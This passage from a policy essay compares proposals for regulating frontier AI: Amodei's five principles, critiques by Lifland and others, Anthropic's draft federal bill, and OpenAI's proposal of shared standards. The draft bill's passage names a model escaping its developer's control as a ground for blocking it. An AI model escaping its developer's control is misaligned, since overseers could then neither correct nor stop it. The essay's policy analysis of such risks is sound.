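### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

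1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
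4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block models that reach set levels of ability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle would turn an if-then commitment into law, and an official body rather than the company would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he suggested no values for the thresholds.

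Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the first three principles and thought the government should be able to block models, though he expected unavoidable disputes over whether a risk was acceptable. To slow development, he preferred a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Officials could count chips more easily than judge a safety argument, but a cap would hold back harmless research as well as dangerous research.

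The fourth principle would add less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule with a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In their simulation, the rule delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers kept using the best model already available to them, which was only slightly behind. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates share most of their assumptions, so their agreement adds little confidence. But the agency could lengthen the wait, and the other principles could slow development too.

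Lifland's larger objection is that a national law can't give developers enough time to learn how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research first and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he rejects a pause.

### The draft bill and the second framework

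Anthropic had asked Congress for less than this in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft that Politico had first reported. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

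Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* pointed out that the draft's wording resembles that of California's law. But California uses those figures to define the risks a company must assess and disclose, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A judge might not call a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths "imminent", although that amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. In June, Amodei had also wanted the government to have the power to block models over automated research. The draft did not list that danger, and less than a month later Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

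The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi doubted that the draft would make people safer than no federal law. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it a "pretty reasonable" bill but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that gives officials much more power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. Bullock preferred Anthropic's provisions on auditors, though, who would work continuously and have better access to information.

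Bullock also gave a fair reason for the court's role, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency shutdown power. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge is a sensible protection against such abuse, but the risk of abuse doesn't explain why the danger has to be imminent or why states should lose their own rules.

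Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes him as saying that ideas about pacing were too new for legislative language, and that some members of Congress would not support a law unless it limited regulation somewhere. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complied with the law.

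Nathan Calvin included the draft in his list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, which thezvi reproduced. Another was the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from the RSP that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. Calvin called it weaker than the RSP and said it had no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of models, which can be dangerous before any release.

Amodei defended both the second framework and the 2026 rewrite of the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, but argued that its overall record was good because it had helped pass SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had pushed for a stronger version than the one that passed.

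His defence of the draft's origins is more convincing than his defence of the framework. A company that wants to pass a bill has to compromise with legislators, but nobody made Anthropic promise less in its legal filing than in its RSP. California's law gives every developer a reason to do the same, because the state can fine developers for breaking their own rules. They can reduce their legal risk by writing weaker rules and keeping their stronger commitments in a document the law does not cover. A minimum standard in the law would remove most of that advantage.

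OpenAI's answer to the same problem relies more on companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards. Diario TI reported that under their plan, companies would agree on the standards and the government would have no specific role. Common standards would make it easier for each company to be careful, but any company could leave the agreement when its rivals seemed to be gaining.

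### Whether the laws reach structural risk

The American laws would do little about people gradually losing influence over the economy and the state. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage that a single incident could cause. Over a decade, companies could replace their staff and governments could stop depending on income tax without any such incident. The draft bill has the same gap, and its imminence requirement widens it.

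Europe's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes harm to "society as a whole". An official could argue that this covers a widespread loss of human control. But the duty falls on model developers, who can't decide how many managers their customers replace. Another part of the AI Act addresses this more directly by requiring human oversight of AI in listed uses such as hiring, lending and public benefits. Those rules bind the businesses that use AI as well as those that sell it, but would not cover most ordinary commercial decisions, such as the pallet makers' purchases.

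Amodei's fourth and fifth principles could slow structural change by delaying the models that drive it, but they would not require anyone to use the extra time to protect human influence. He addressed that problem separately in June, suggesting wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff and, if necessary, a universal basic income or a share in capital. He also wanted courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons. These proposals address the mechanisms described by Kulveit and colleagues more directly than any capability threshold does, but they are not among his five principles for a frontier AI law.
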